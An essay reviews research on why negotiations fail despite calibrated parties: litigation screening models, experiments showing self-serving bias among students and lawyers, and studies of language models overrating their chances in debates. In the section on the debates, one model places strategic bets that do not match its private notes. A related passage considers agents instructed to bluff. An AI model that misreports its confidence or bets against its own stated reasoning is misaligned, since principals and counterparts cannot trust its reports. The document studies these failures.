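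Much of this disagreement is about what to call the same event. For lawsuits, Slantchev and Tarar's objection seems right, because a plaintiff can drop the case or a defendant can pay the whole claim alone, but any compromise requires both to agree. Fey and Ramsay's inference still matters, because a litigant who sees that the other side is ready for trial should usually become less confident of winning. A litigant can avoid this conclusion by deciding that the other side is deluded, in which case its readiness for trial is no evidence of who will win.

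### How a trial can happen when nobody is mistaken

Early economic studies of litigation explained trials by the two sides' different expectations about the outcome. Later studies, as Fearon notes, traced those expectations to private information. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, the side without the information makes the offer. Suppose the plaintiff receives 100 if it wins, and a trial costs each side 10. The defendant knows whether its chance of losing is 20% or 60%, but the plaintiff knows only that the two are equally likely.

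A defendant with a 20% chance of losing 100 in damages at trial expects to pay 20 plus 10 in fees, so it will pay up to 30 to settle. A defendant with a 60% chance of losing will pay up to 70. The plaintiff's two sensible demands are therefore 30 and 70.

| Plaintiff's demand | If the defendant's chance of losing is 20% | If it is 60% | Plaintiff's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Settles for 30 | Settles for 30 | 30 |
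| 70 | Goes to trial, where the plaintiff nets 10 on average | Settles for 70 | 40 |

The plaintiff does better by demanding 70, even though this sends half the cases to trial. Each trial wastes 20 in fees.

Both parties are unbiased and well calibrated. The plaintiff gives itself a 40% chance, and if every such case went to trial, plaintiffs would win 40% of them. The defendant in the stronger position gives itself an 80% chance, which is also correct. Yet the two estimates add up to 120%, so the parties begin with mutual optimism in the ordinary sense. The forecast gap of 20 points is the largest the settlement condition allows, and both could have accepted a payment of 30, but they go to trial because the plaintiff gambled on getting more.

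The plaintiff learns from the refusal that its chance of winning is only 20%, so the optimism is gone by the time the trial starts. The two sides now agree about the odds, and both would do better with any settlement between 10 and 30 than at trial. But the gamble of demanding 70 works only if defendants believe that the first demand is final. If they expected the plaintiff to reopen talks after a refusal, defendants with weak cases would also refuse and wait for the lower demand.

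Higher legal costs make the high demand less attractive. If a trial costs each side c, the safe demand brings in 20 + c, while the high demand still averages 40, so the plaintiff makes the safe demand once c exceeds 20. The choice also depends on the mix of cases. When c is 10, the high demand is worth making only if more than a third of defendants have the weaker case.

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1986) studied the opposite arrangement, in which the informed side makes the offer. With the same numbers, a defendant with a 60% chance of losing might offer 50, which is what the plaintiff would net at trial, and one with a 20% chance might offer 10. If the plaintiff always accepted 10, every defendant would offer it. The plaintiff can prevent this by refusing the low offer two times out of three. A defendant with a weak case who bluffs then pays 10 a third of the time and 70 the rest,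 which averages 50, the same as the honest offer. A third of all cases go to trial, and in each of them the plaintiff has already inferred from the offer that its chance of winning is 20%, so the two sides agree about the odds before the trial begins.

### What court records show

The two explanations predict that different kinds of cases go to trial. In the first screening example, plaintiffs would win 40% of disputes if every dispute were tried, but they win only 20% of those that reach court, because informed defendants settle the cases they are likely to lose. When both sides make random errors, as in Priest and Klein's model, the close cases go to trial. Klerman and Lee's malpractice claims look more like the screening example, since the weaker cases went to trial more often and a doctor often knows better than the patient what went wrong.

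Direct comparisons of the two theories have favored optimism. According to Colzani and Santos-Pinto, Waldfogel (1998) compared optimism with one-sided private information using civil litigation data and found support for optimism. Farmer and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion from salary arbitration in Major League Baseball, where the arbitrator must choose either the player's final figure or the club's. Baseball is a useful setting because a player's record is public, so either side has less to hide. Colzani and Santos-Pinto also list Merlo and Tang (2019) among the empirical studies that link failed settlements to mutual optimism.

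These results are evidence against the idea that only one side has private information, and weaker evidence that litigants are biased. If only the supplier has seen an email and only the buyer has seen an invoice, their forecasts will differ in both directions, and a researcher who sees only filings, settlements and verdicts may struggle to distinguish this from bias. An experimenter can rule out private information by giving both sides the same file.

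### Would AI agents share a prior?

Two copies of one language model come close to having a common prior. They have the same trained weights, so if they receive the same file and the same question, their forecasts should differ only because of randomness in text generation. In a real negotiation, though, each copy would have its own client's documents and instructions, and would know which side it was on. A shared prior also doesn't correct errors that both copies make. If both overrate the plaintiff's case, they will settle easily, but the defendant will pay too much.

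Copies would still have to exchange forecasts honestly, and their principals may not want them to. Some current agents are surprisingly open. When the agent in Anthropic's employee market announced its full $100 budget for a bicycle, it revealed what a screening seller would most like to know. But a principal who loses money this way will probably tell the agent to keep quiet or bluff, and the other side will then have as little reason to believe the agent as Berlin had to believe St. Petersburg.

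Agents from different developers may have learned from much of the same public text, but they may still assign different probabilities given the same evidence. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train their negotiating systems separately and deploy them without coordinating. They observe that when agents lack information about each other, more than one set of beliefs can be reasonable.

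This could do a lot of damage when one agent threatens another. Suppose firm A's agent demands 50 from firm B and says it has irrevocably bound itself to sue if B refuses. A lawsuit would cost B 100, so B's agent should pay if it thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. Both agents have seen the same public record of how such agents behave. A's agent concludes that B's agent will put the chance at 70%, so it binds itself. B's agent actually puts it at 30% and refuses, and the lawsuit goes ahead. If both agents had used the same method to get a probability from the record, A's agent would have known whether the threat would work, and would not have made one that was certain to fail.

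Developers could therefore agree in advance on how their agents will form such probabilities, at least for the most serious disputes. One objection is that they would have to bargain over the prior, since a firm that expects to receive threats wants a method that gives low numbers, and one that expects to make them wants high numbers. Asking each agent for its probability and averaging the answers would also fail, because each could gain by misreporting. Another objection is that developers who can cooperate this closely could build one system to decide the dispute. Agreeing on a procedure for rare emergencies may be easier, but it still requires rivals to cooperate.

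Agents that agree about every probability can also fail to make a deal because they disagree about what is fair. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. Suppose one deal gives the two firms 8 and 2, and another gives them 4 each. Both firms would do better with either deal than with none, but an agent trained to maximize the total will hold out for the first, and one trained to protect the worse-off party will hold out for the second.

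Stastny and colleagues tested learning algorithms designed to promote cooperation in simple games of this kind, including one in which two players collect coins on a grid. The algorithms failed to cooperate when they followed different standards of fairness. Agents that could switch between standards cooperated significantly more often, but some failures remained, because an agent that readily adopts the other side's standard is easy to exploit, and one that guards against exploitation will sometimes refuse a reasonable partner. The researchers used small programs and chose the standards for them, so the experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would occur with language models.

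In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) questions whether advanced agents would want to learn each other's plans. In his model, two agents can bind themselves to bargaining strategies before they meet, and each can choose whether to find out what the other has committed to. Suppose Bob would commit to a high demand only if he expected Alice to see it and give way. Alice may then refuse to look until she has made her own commitment. If Bob reasons the same way, they may lock in demands for 50% and 70% of the same resource. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agents have deliberately avoided the exchange that would bring their beliefs together.

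DiGiovanni doesn't assume that capable agents will have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments. They might learn to predict each other from experience, but an agent's record in small, routine deals may be a poor guide to what it will do in a large, unusual one, and its strategy may have changed since. His model is a sketch, however, with no experimental support. It assumes that agents can make fully credible commitments and have no private information, and neither assumption holds for two chatbots negotiating a settlement today.

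Verdicts are easier to learn about than an opponent's commitments, because courts publish thousands of them. Developers can score their models' forecasts against past cases, which may bring different developers' models into closer agreement. Even perfectly calibrated agents could fail to settle, as the parties in the screening example do half the time.

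## Does being given a side bias people's forecasts?

To test whether being given a side biases people's forecasts, experimenters have given both sides the same case file. They assign the sides at random, so that nobody can choose the side they already agree with.

### The motorcycle case

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind with 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. They condensed the file from a real Texas lawsuit in which a car had hit a motorcyclist from behind at an intersection with poor sight lines. The motorcyclist wanted $100,000. No witness saw the collision. The driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether it had any effect. The motorcyclist may have been careless too, and would get nothing under Texas law if he or she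 was more to blame than the driver. A judge could plausibly have awarded anything from zero to a large sum.

The experimenters randomly assigned students to play the motorcyclist or the driver. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge who had read the same file awarded, and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, which gave them a small reason to forecast honestly instead of stating a bargaining position. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the "judge" was actually an expert in civil litigation, who valued the claim at $30,560. The experimenters were comparing the two sides with each other, so the result doesn't depend on whether that figure was right.

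The plaintiffs' guesses were $14,527 higher than the defendants' on average, a difference of almost half the award. Their figures for a fair settlement were $17,709 higher. Pairs who were further apart on these questions took longer to settle and were more likely not to settle at all.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rules of the same team's next experiment. Each pair had half an hour and made sealed bids every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the pair tried again. A pair that never agreed had to accept the judge's award, and by then each side had spent $25,000. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of real money.

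Under these rules, agreeing at the first bid saves the two sides $50,000 in fees, more than three times the average gap of $14,527 between their forecasts. The saving falls by $10,000 with every failed bid, to $20,000 at the fourth bid and $10,000 at the fifth. A pair with the average gap that cares only about money therefore has a bargaining range for the first 20 minutes and none after that.

Pairs that fail to settle usually have forecasts much further apart than average. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 49 pairs of business students. The plaintiff's forecast was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not. A gap of $41,800 leaves room for a deal only at the first bid.

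### Learning one's side after reading the file

The 1993 results don't establish whether the forecast gap causes impasse. Stubbornness might lead people to insist that a judge would side with them and also to refuse to compromise, in which case the gap would predict impasse without causing it.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, addressed this problem by varying when people learned their side. Some pairs learned it before they read the file, as in the earlier experiment. Others read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair, and only then learned their side. All pairs negotiated under the same rules for the same stakes, and everyone knew their side before the first bid. A liking for hard bargaining should therefore have affected both groups equally.

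Of the pairs who knew their side while reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. The plaintiffs' forecasts were about $18,500 higher than the defendants' in the first group and about $7,000 higher in the second. Pairs were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference in failure rates was caused by when they learned their side, not by stubborn personalities.

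The $7,000 gap must be due to chance, because people who don't yet have a side cannot favor it. The future plaintiffs in that group happened to guess higher. A chance difference that large is a reason not to read much into the exact dollar figures from any one of these experiments.

It is also unclear which part of the change in timing mattered. People in the second group read the file neutrally, but they also wrote down a neutral estimate before learning their role, and may have felt bound by it. According to Autor, the experimenters hypothesized that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

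Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role while reading again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. In a Bayesian analysis, the data shifted most of the credibility to a model in which when participants learn their role makes no difference to settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful, which seems generous. The effect was in the same direction, but another experimenter should probably expect a smaller fall in impasse than the original one from 28% to 6%.

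### Why a reward for accuracy doesn't help

The usual explanation for the gap is that people give more weight to evidence that helps their own side. In the 1993 experiment, both sides remembered more of their own arguments than of their opponent's, and both thought a judge would find their own arguments better. In 1995, participants rated 16 arguments, eight for each side, by how important they thought a judge would find them. Autor notes that the assigned role no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for differences in perception. Hippel and Hoeppner likewise found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments explained the whole effect of timing on settlement.

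This evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that timing matters, because the experimenters could randomly assign the timing but not whether people weighed arguments in their own favor. Also, people in the 1995 experiment rated the arguments after negotiating, so a bad-tempered negotiation may have influenced their ratings.

People read other kinds of evidence in the same partisan way. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril, who asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to count the fouls in a rough football game between their universities. Each group counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

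One explanation for this is *coherence-based reasoning*. When someone has to draw one conclusion from conflicting evidence, a slight lean toward one conclusion tends to make the evidence against it look weaker, which in turn makes the conclusion look more certain. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, found this pattern among people who played a prosecutor or a defense lawyer in a criminal case. Participants' predictions of the court's ruling favored the side they had been on, even though they made them after they had stopped acting in the role and could earn €100 for accuracy. Telling them that the prediction was meant to prepare for plea bargaining did not remove the bias.

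The $1 bonus in the motorcycle experiments was too small to prove much, but €100 is a large sum for an hour or so of work. If people had been exaggerating to improve their bargaining position, the money should have made them stop. It would do little to correct the forecasts of people who believed them, because a distorted reading of the file feels accurate to the person making it. Thinking harder about the case could just give them more reasons for the same conclusion. In the 1997 experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case removed the bias, perhaps because it made them look at evidence they had discounted.

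### Lawyers with no stake of their own

In the motorcycle experiments, the students played the parties themselves and kept the money they won. Experiments on advocates are the closer comparison for AI agents, because a lawyer also bargains with somebody else's money.

Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed law students at the end of a moot court competition, in which students argue an imaginary appeal. At three of the four law schools, sides were assigned effectively at random. The cases were closely balanced, yet on average the students on each side believed the merits favored their client. By then they had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case, so the bias might have built up slowly as they worked on their arguments.

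Being given a side can bias people's forecasts in less than an hour. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used data from 391 students in corporate law classes at two leading American law schools. The students argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading in groups of three, with one representing the government, one representing the accused trader and one acting as the judge. Most had 15 to 30 minutes to read a short description of the case and ten minutes to argue it. Half of the government's lawyers then predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the trader's lawyers and 40% of the judges. The difference was about the same among students who had received their roles five days earlier.

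In two of the six semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they had been acting as advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder made no detectable difference, but only 51 of the students who saw it had argued for a side, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

Spamann's percentages are the shares of students who predicted that a particular side would win, and the difference between the two groups' probability estimates is smaller. The students were about 71% sure of their predictions on average. If that was true on both sides, the government's lawyers gave the government roughly a 50% chance of winning and the trader's lawyers gave the government about 37%, a gap of about 13 points. In the $100,000 lawsuit with $30,000 in trial costs, a gap of that size narrows the bargaining range but leaves plenty of room to settle.

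The students had also just argued the case aloud, which may have strengthened their belief in their side. Practising lawyers usually have to advise a client before they argue anything. But they rarely study a case neutrally first, because they hear about it from the client who wants to hire them.

Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle file to 468 students from twelve law schools, who acted as the parties' lawyers. They raised all the sums by half for inflation, which made the claim $150,000, and offered gift cards of $50 or $100 for the ten closest guesses. About half the students listed the weaknesses of their case before predicting the award. Among those who did not, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted an award $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did. The gap was about 5% of the claim, compared with 15% in 1993. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

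Acting for a client may weaken the bias, but Stark and Milyavsky also offered larger prizes, explained the relevant law and set the task as online homework. Any of these changes could have reduced the gap.

The students' predictions varied much more within each side than they differed on average between the sides. The standard deviation of the predictions was about $34,500. Suppose a trial would cost 30% of the claim, or $45,000, and the predictions followed a bell curve. If two lawyers were drawn at random from opposite sides, their predictions would be too far apart for them to settle about 23% of the time. Without role bias, this would happen about 18% of the time, and with a bias as large as the one in 1993, about 32%. Ordinary disagreement about an ambiguous file, as in Priest and Klein's model, would cause most of these trials, and role bias would cause the rest.

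Stark and Milyavsky also used a questionnaire to measure how strongly the students preferred clear answers to ambiguity. The stronger the preference, the more the students favored their own side. In the sample as a whole, only the 14% with the highest scores showed a statistically significant bias in their forecasts.

### Does experience cure it?

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed experienced lawyers, who might be expected to forecast better than law students, and found that they were still somewhat too hopeful about meeting their minimum goals. Their role may not have caused this, because nobody assigned them to their sides. Eigen and Listokin point out that lawyers choose whom to work for, and someone who thinks injured people usually deserve to win may choose to represent them. Stark and Milyavsky add that the researchers didn't ask the lawyers whether their minimum goals were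 forecasts or ideas of what would be fair.

Stark and Milyavsky also cite a 2008 study of about 2,000 civil trials in California by Randall Kiser and colleagues, who looked for cases in which a party had turned down an offer better than the result it got at trial. Plaintiffs had done so in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%. These mistakes cost defendants $1.14 million on average, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. Lawyers with more years of practice did no better.

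These error rates are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because well-calibrated litigants could also produce frequent small errors by plaintiffs and rare large ones by defendants. A plaintiff who refuses $50,000 for a 40% chance of winning $200,000 has made a reasonable bet, worth $80,000 on average before fees, but will lose 60% of the time, and each loss will be counted as a mistake. A defendant who goes to trial at the same odds will be wrong less often but will lose more each time.

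There is still good reason to doubt that experience removes the bias. Babcock and colleagues argue that lawyers could notice it only after repeatedly going to trial and doing worse than they expected, and even then they could blame unfair judges. Since most cases settle, few lawyers get much of this feedback.

Hiring a biased expert may still help a party that is even more biased. Ashenfelter and Dahl (2005), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's figure. Their data suggest that expert representatives may have moderated the parties' biases in the system's early years. Over time almost everybody hired one, and the experts' main job became influencing the arbitrator.

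### Forecasts or fairness?

Being given a side also changes what people think they deserve, perhaps more than it changes their forecasts. In the 1993 study, the two sides disagreed more about what was fair than about what the judge would award. Stark and Milyavsky separated the two questions more clearly by asking for a fair settlement "irrespective of the judge's award". Among students who had not listed the weaknesses in their case, the two sides' answers differed by $16,351, twice the gap between their forecasts.

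People will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair, as Loewenstein explained in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*. A party that cared only about money would accept any settlement better than its expected result at trial. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Participants tended to consider outcomes that favored them fair, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strikes lasted.

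The 1995 experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because people who learned their side late made both their forecasts and their fairness judgments before learning it. The fees suggest that forecasts alone were not enough to cause most of the impasses. Even the pairs who failed to settle in 1997, whose forecasts were $41,800 apart on average, typically had a bargaining range at the first bid. They may have been holding out for what they thought was fair, or hoping that the other side would give in first.

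An AI agent with no sense of being cheated might accept the first bid when a person with the same forecast would refuse it, though an agent that has picked up human ideas of fairness might refuse it too.

Research on arbitration gives another reason to doubt that forecasts fully explain failed bargaining. Bazerman and Farber compared final-offer arbitration with conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can award any amount. Using models of how arbitrators behave, they calculated how wide the bargaining range would be if both sides expected the same award. This range was wider under conventional arbitration, so differences in expectations should have blocked fewer deals there. They concluded that such differences alone do not adequately explain why unions and employers fail to agree.

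The best-known evidence from real negotiations is also about fairness. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, studied pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where negotiators argue from salaries in comparable districts. The researchers surveyed union and school board presidents, asking each to list districts comparable to their own. They predicted that the unions would list districts with higher salaries than the boards did, and that strikes would be more common where the two lists were further apart. Babcock and Loewenstein report that the survey supported both predictions.

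These were experienced people bargaining over real salaries, which answers some of the doubts about students and $1 bonuses. But nobody assigned the districts their lists at random, and Autor points out that some other feature of a district might cause both the disagreement and the strike. Autor also notes that a union president might name well-paid districts as a tactic, without believing they are the right comparison. The lists also contain no forecast of who would win a strike. A union and a school board could agree on how long a strike would last and what it would achieve, yet still end up in one because each thinks the other's offer is unfair.

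## Do language models overrate their own chances of winning?

In debates, language models have overrated their chances by more than the law students did. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba debate one another on six policy motions, such as whether voters should be able to force a state governor into a recall election. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two sides wrote at the same time, so a model could read only its opponent's earlier speeches. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and wrote down its reasons.

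Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told in the prompt that its opponent was an equally competent copy. In one of these three, the copies could also see each other's bets, and in another, they were also told that they had exactly a 50% chance of winning.

| Debaters | Average confidence after the opening speech | Average confidence after the closing speech | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
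|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told that the odds were even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The average confidence in winning across both sides rose during the debates in all four conditions. It should have been 50% at every stage, because one side wins each debate and the other loses. A strong rebuttal should make the model that reads it less confident and its opponent more confident, which leaves the average unchanged.

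Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening bets, so many students must have expected to lose. In the debates between different models, no model finished at 50% or below.

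Some models were much more overconfident than others. Against copies of themselves, Alibaba's QwQ-32B raised its estimate of its chance of winning from 71% to 88%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56% to 68%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash began at 43% and ended at 49%, so on average it was not overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models, reasoning models or models with better benchmark scores were less overconfident.

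### How far to trust the debates

Nobody knows who really won these debates. Prasad and Nguyen had six AI judges score the debates between different models, but the judges were unanimous in only 38% of them, and two of the three models used as judges were also debaters. The judges gave 72% of the debates to the side arguing against the motion, although Prasad and Nguyen had tried to choose balanced motions. They left the verdicts out of their main findings.

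The case for overconfidence doesn't depend on the jury's verdicts. If the Opposition wins 72% of the time, an Opposition debater who bets 72 is right, but the other side should then bet 28, so the two bets should still average 50. The imbalance does undermine the smaller claim that a model debating its copy must have a 50% chance of winning. Two equally good debaters have unequal chances if one has the easier side, so the prompt stating even odds may have been wrong.

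Selection and private information can make litigants look overconfident when they aren't, but they don't explain the debaters' high bets either. In Priest and Klein's model, litigants at trial look overconfident because pairs with similar forecasts have already settled. Every debate ran to its end, so no such pairs dropped out. Each debater had a little private information, since it had read its own closing speech but not its opponent's. That could lead two well-calibrated debaters to both bet above 50% in the same debate, but their bets would still average about 50% over 60 debates.

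The debates between copies are the cleanest evidence, because a model that knows it faces its own copy has no reason to assume it is the stronger debater. The copies that could see each other's bets also came close to meeting the conditions of Aumann's theorem, since they read nearly the same transcript and exchanged forecasts. Their confidence still rose to 74%, almost the same as when the bets were private.

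In a further run, Prasad and Nguyen described the opponent as a highly skilled debater, although it was another copy of the same model. This made little difference to the models' initial estimates of their chance of winning, which still started at 64% and rose to 71% by the end. Prompts that made the models consider why they might lose worked better, limiting the rise to 3 percentage points.

Telling copies that the odds were even had the largest effect, but some models may have just repeated the number. OpenAI's o3-mini bet exactly 50 after every opening and every closing speech. About half of the later rise to 57.1% came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen Max, which had opened at 36% and 43%, so part of the rise was these two models correcting their excessive pessimism. The other eight models still averaged 57% at the end.

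A more serious weakness is that, under the betting rules, a model's best bet is not its true probability of winning. The winner received its own bet plus its opponent's, and the loser forfeited its bet. If this means that the winner gets its own bet back and takes the opponent's, a larger bet can only increase a model's losses, so the best bet is zero. If the winner also gains an amount equal to its own bet, any model with a better than even chance of winning should bet 100.

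At least one model bet strategically, expecting its copy to bet high and deciding to "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend". To see how common this was, Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the bets with the models' private notes. It judged 12% of the private bets between copies to be higher than the notes justified, but only 3% of those between different models, where confidence was highest. Strategic betting probably explains little of the overall result.

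In a smaller experiment of 28 four-round debates, five of the models opened at only 49.7% and rose to 58.6%. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low start to the choice of models, but something else in the set-up must have lowered the first bets, because the same five had opened at an average of about 73% in the three-round debates between different models and at 59% against copies. The rise during the debate is the more consistent finding, because it appeared in this experiment as well.

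### Newer models and other tests

Prasad and Nguyen ran their debates between February and May 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated them with 2026 models. Related tests give mixed results. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers did not lose confidence after criticism, and neither model's confidence fell below 60%.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that debate among copies of small open models made confidence a worse guide to correctness. On a set of hard exam questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it checked its work alone. After it debated with copies of itself, the difference was 1.4 points. Most confidence scores in these experiments were 100 out of 100.

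In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked more recent models to elaborate on their own answers over several turns, and they did not become steadily more confident. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 3 points on average, while that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. The models had no opponent, and each answered only 15 questions in this part of the study, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave in a contest.

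### From confidence to a forecast gap

If each side puts its own chance of winning at c, the plaintiff's forecast of a plaintiff win is c and the defendant's is 1 − c. The forecast gap is then

c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

If the two sides state different figures, c is their average. In the $100,000 lawsuit with trial costs of $15,000 a side, the parties can settle only if the gap is 0.30 or less, which means their confidence averages at most 65%.

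| Debaters | Gap after the opening speech | Gap after the closing speech | Bargaining range after the closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 0.46 | 0.67 | none, about $37,000 short |
| Copies | 0.28 | 0.50 | none, about $20,000 short |
| Copies told that the odds were even | 0.00 | 0.14 | about $16,000 wide |

If these debaters were litigants, copies of the same model could settle before hearing each other's arguments, with about $2,000 to spare, but not afterwards. Different models could not settle at either point. By the end, the two sides would prefer a settlement only if a trial cost them more than two-thirds of the claim in total. Spamann's law students were only about 13 points apart. The college debaters' average of 65% implies a gap of 30 points, exactly at the threshold for settlement.

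Large gaps were common. The final gap was above 0.50 in at least 62% of the debates between different models, because both sides put their chance of winning above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves, the average final gap was above 0.30 for all but two of the ten models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model.

All of this assumes that an agent would reject settlements based on its stated confidence. A model might bet 80 on winning a debate and still accept an offer of half of a claim. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the assumption some support, but the models in that study answered multiple-choice questions, which are very different from settlement offers.

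The conversion also treats a debate like a lawsuit. A debater's chances depend partly on its own speeches, so the figures mix overconfidence in its skill with a self-serving reading of the case. A court rules largely on evidence that the negotiators did not create. Two agents forecasting a verdict from the same file might therefore disagree less than these debaters did. The figures of 0.50 and 0.67 show that mutual optimism among models can be large enough to prevent settlements, but they are poor estimates of how much two legal agents would disagree.

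### Why models trust their own answers

Part of the cause may be how developers turn a language model into a chatbot. A model first learns to predict text. In *post-training*, developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They also put each conversation into a chat format, which marks which words came from the user and which came from the model.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on multiple-choice exam questions. It tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and separated the effects of post-training and the chat format. Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but added about 13 percentage points to the error, and the chat format added almost 3 more.

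Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a possible reason for the effect of post-training. Developers often use an automated scorer to reward good answers, and Leng and colleagues (2025) found that such scorers tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers are right. A model trained this way learns to sound confident.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for their confidence. The researchers call this an *ownership bias*. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

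The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, including the three wrong ones, so the models had not necessarily chosen these answers. A model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message. A single model can therefore make the same error as the two firms whose estimates of their chances added up to 140%.

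This may matter when two copies of a model negotiate, because each copy's record shows its own arguments as its replies and the other side's as messages from outside. Each copy could then give more credit to its own half of the same exchange. This would help explain why confidence rose during the debates, since each speech a model gave added to the text it had produced itself. It is still a guess, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objectively correct answers.

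*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) provides similar evidence. A model that saw its first answer again tended to stick to it, but this tendency almost vanished when researchers told it that the answer came from a different model. The study also found that models were underconfident when criticized, which is the opposite of what happened in the debates. This may be because debaters are instructed to win.

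Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced ownership bias without retraining the models. They presented a model's answer as if a user had written it, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. This reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on how they asked. The models still weren't well calibrated, since their totals for the four options were well above 100%. A firm could try something similar with a negotiating agent by pasting both sides' arguments into a new conversation as a user's text and asking for the forecast there.

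### Calibration in late 2026

The best recent figures on whether models know their limits come from factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 such questions for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and models can decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

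A year later, the leading models differed greatly. Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates on it, at 4% each.

The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, still guesses a lot. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it must have got about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly.

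These rates measure calibration only indirectly, because they record whether a model answers but not how confident it is. A model can also keep its rate low by declining whenever it is unsure. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 as judges of summaries written by other systems. Ratings based on the models' stated confidence agreed more closely with expert ratings in each newer generation. A judge of summaries has no side to favor, so the finding doesn't show that a negotiator would be equally objective.

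Models are still poor at forecasting their own success on hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It also gave a probability for each. Of these problems, 87 were clearly stated and still unsolved when it made the forecast. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87, but it solved nine.

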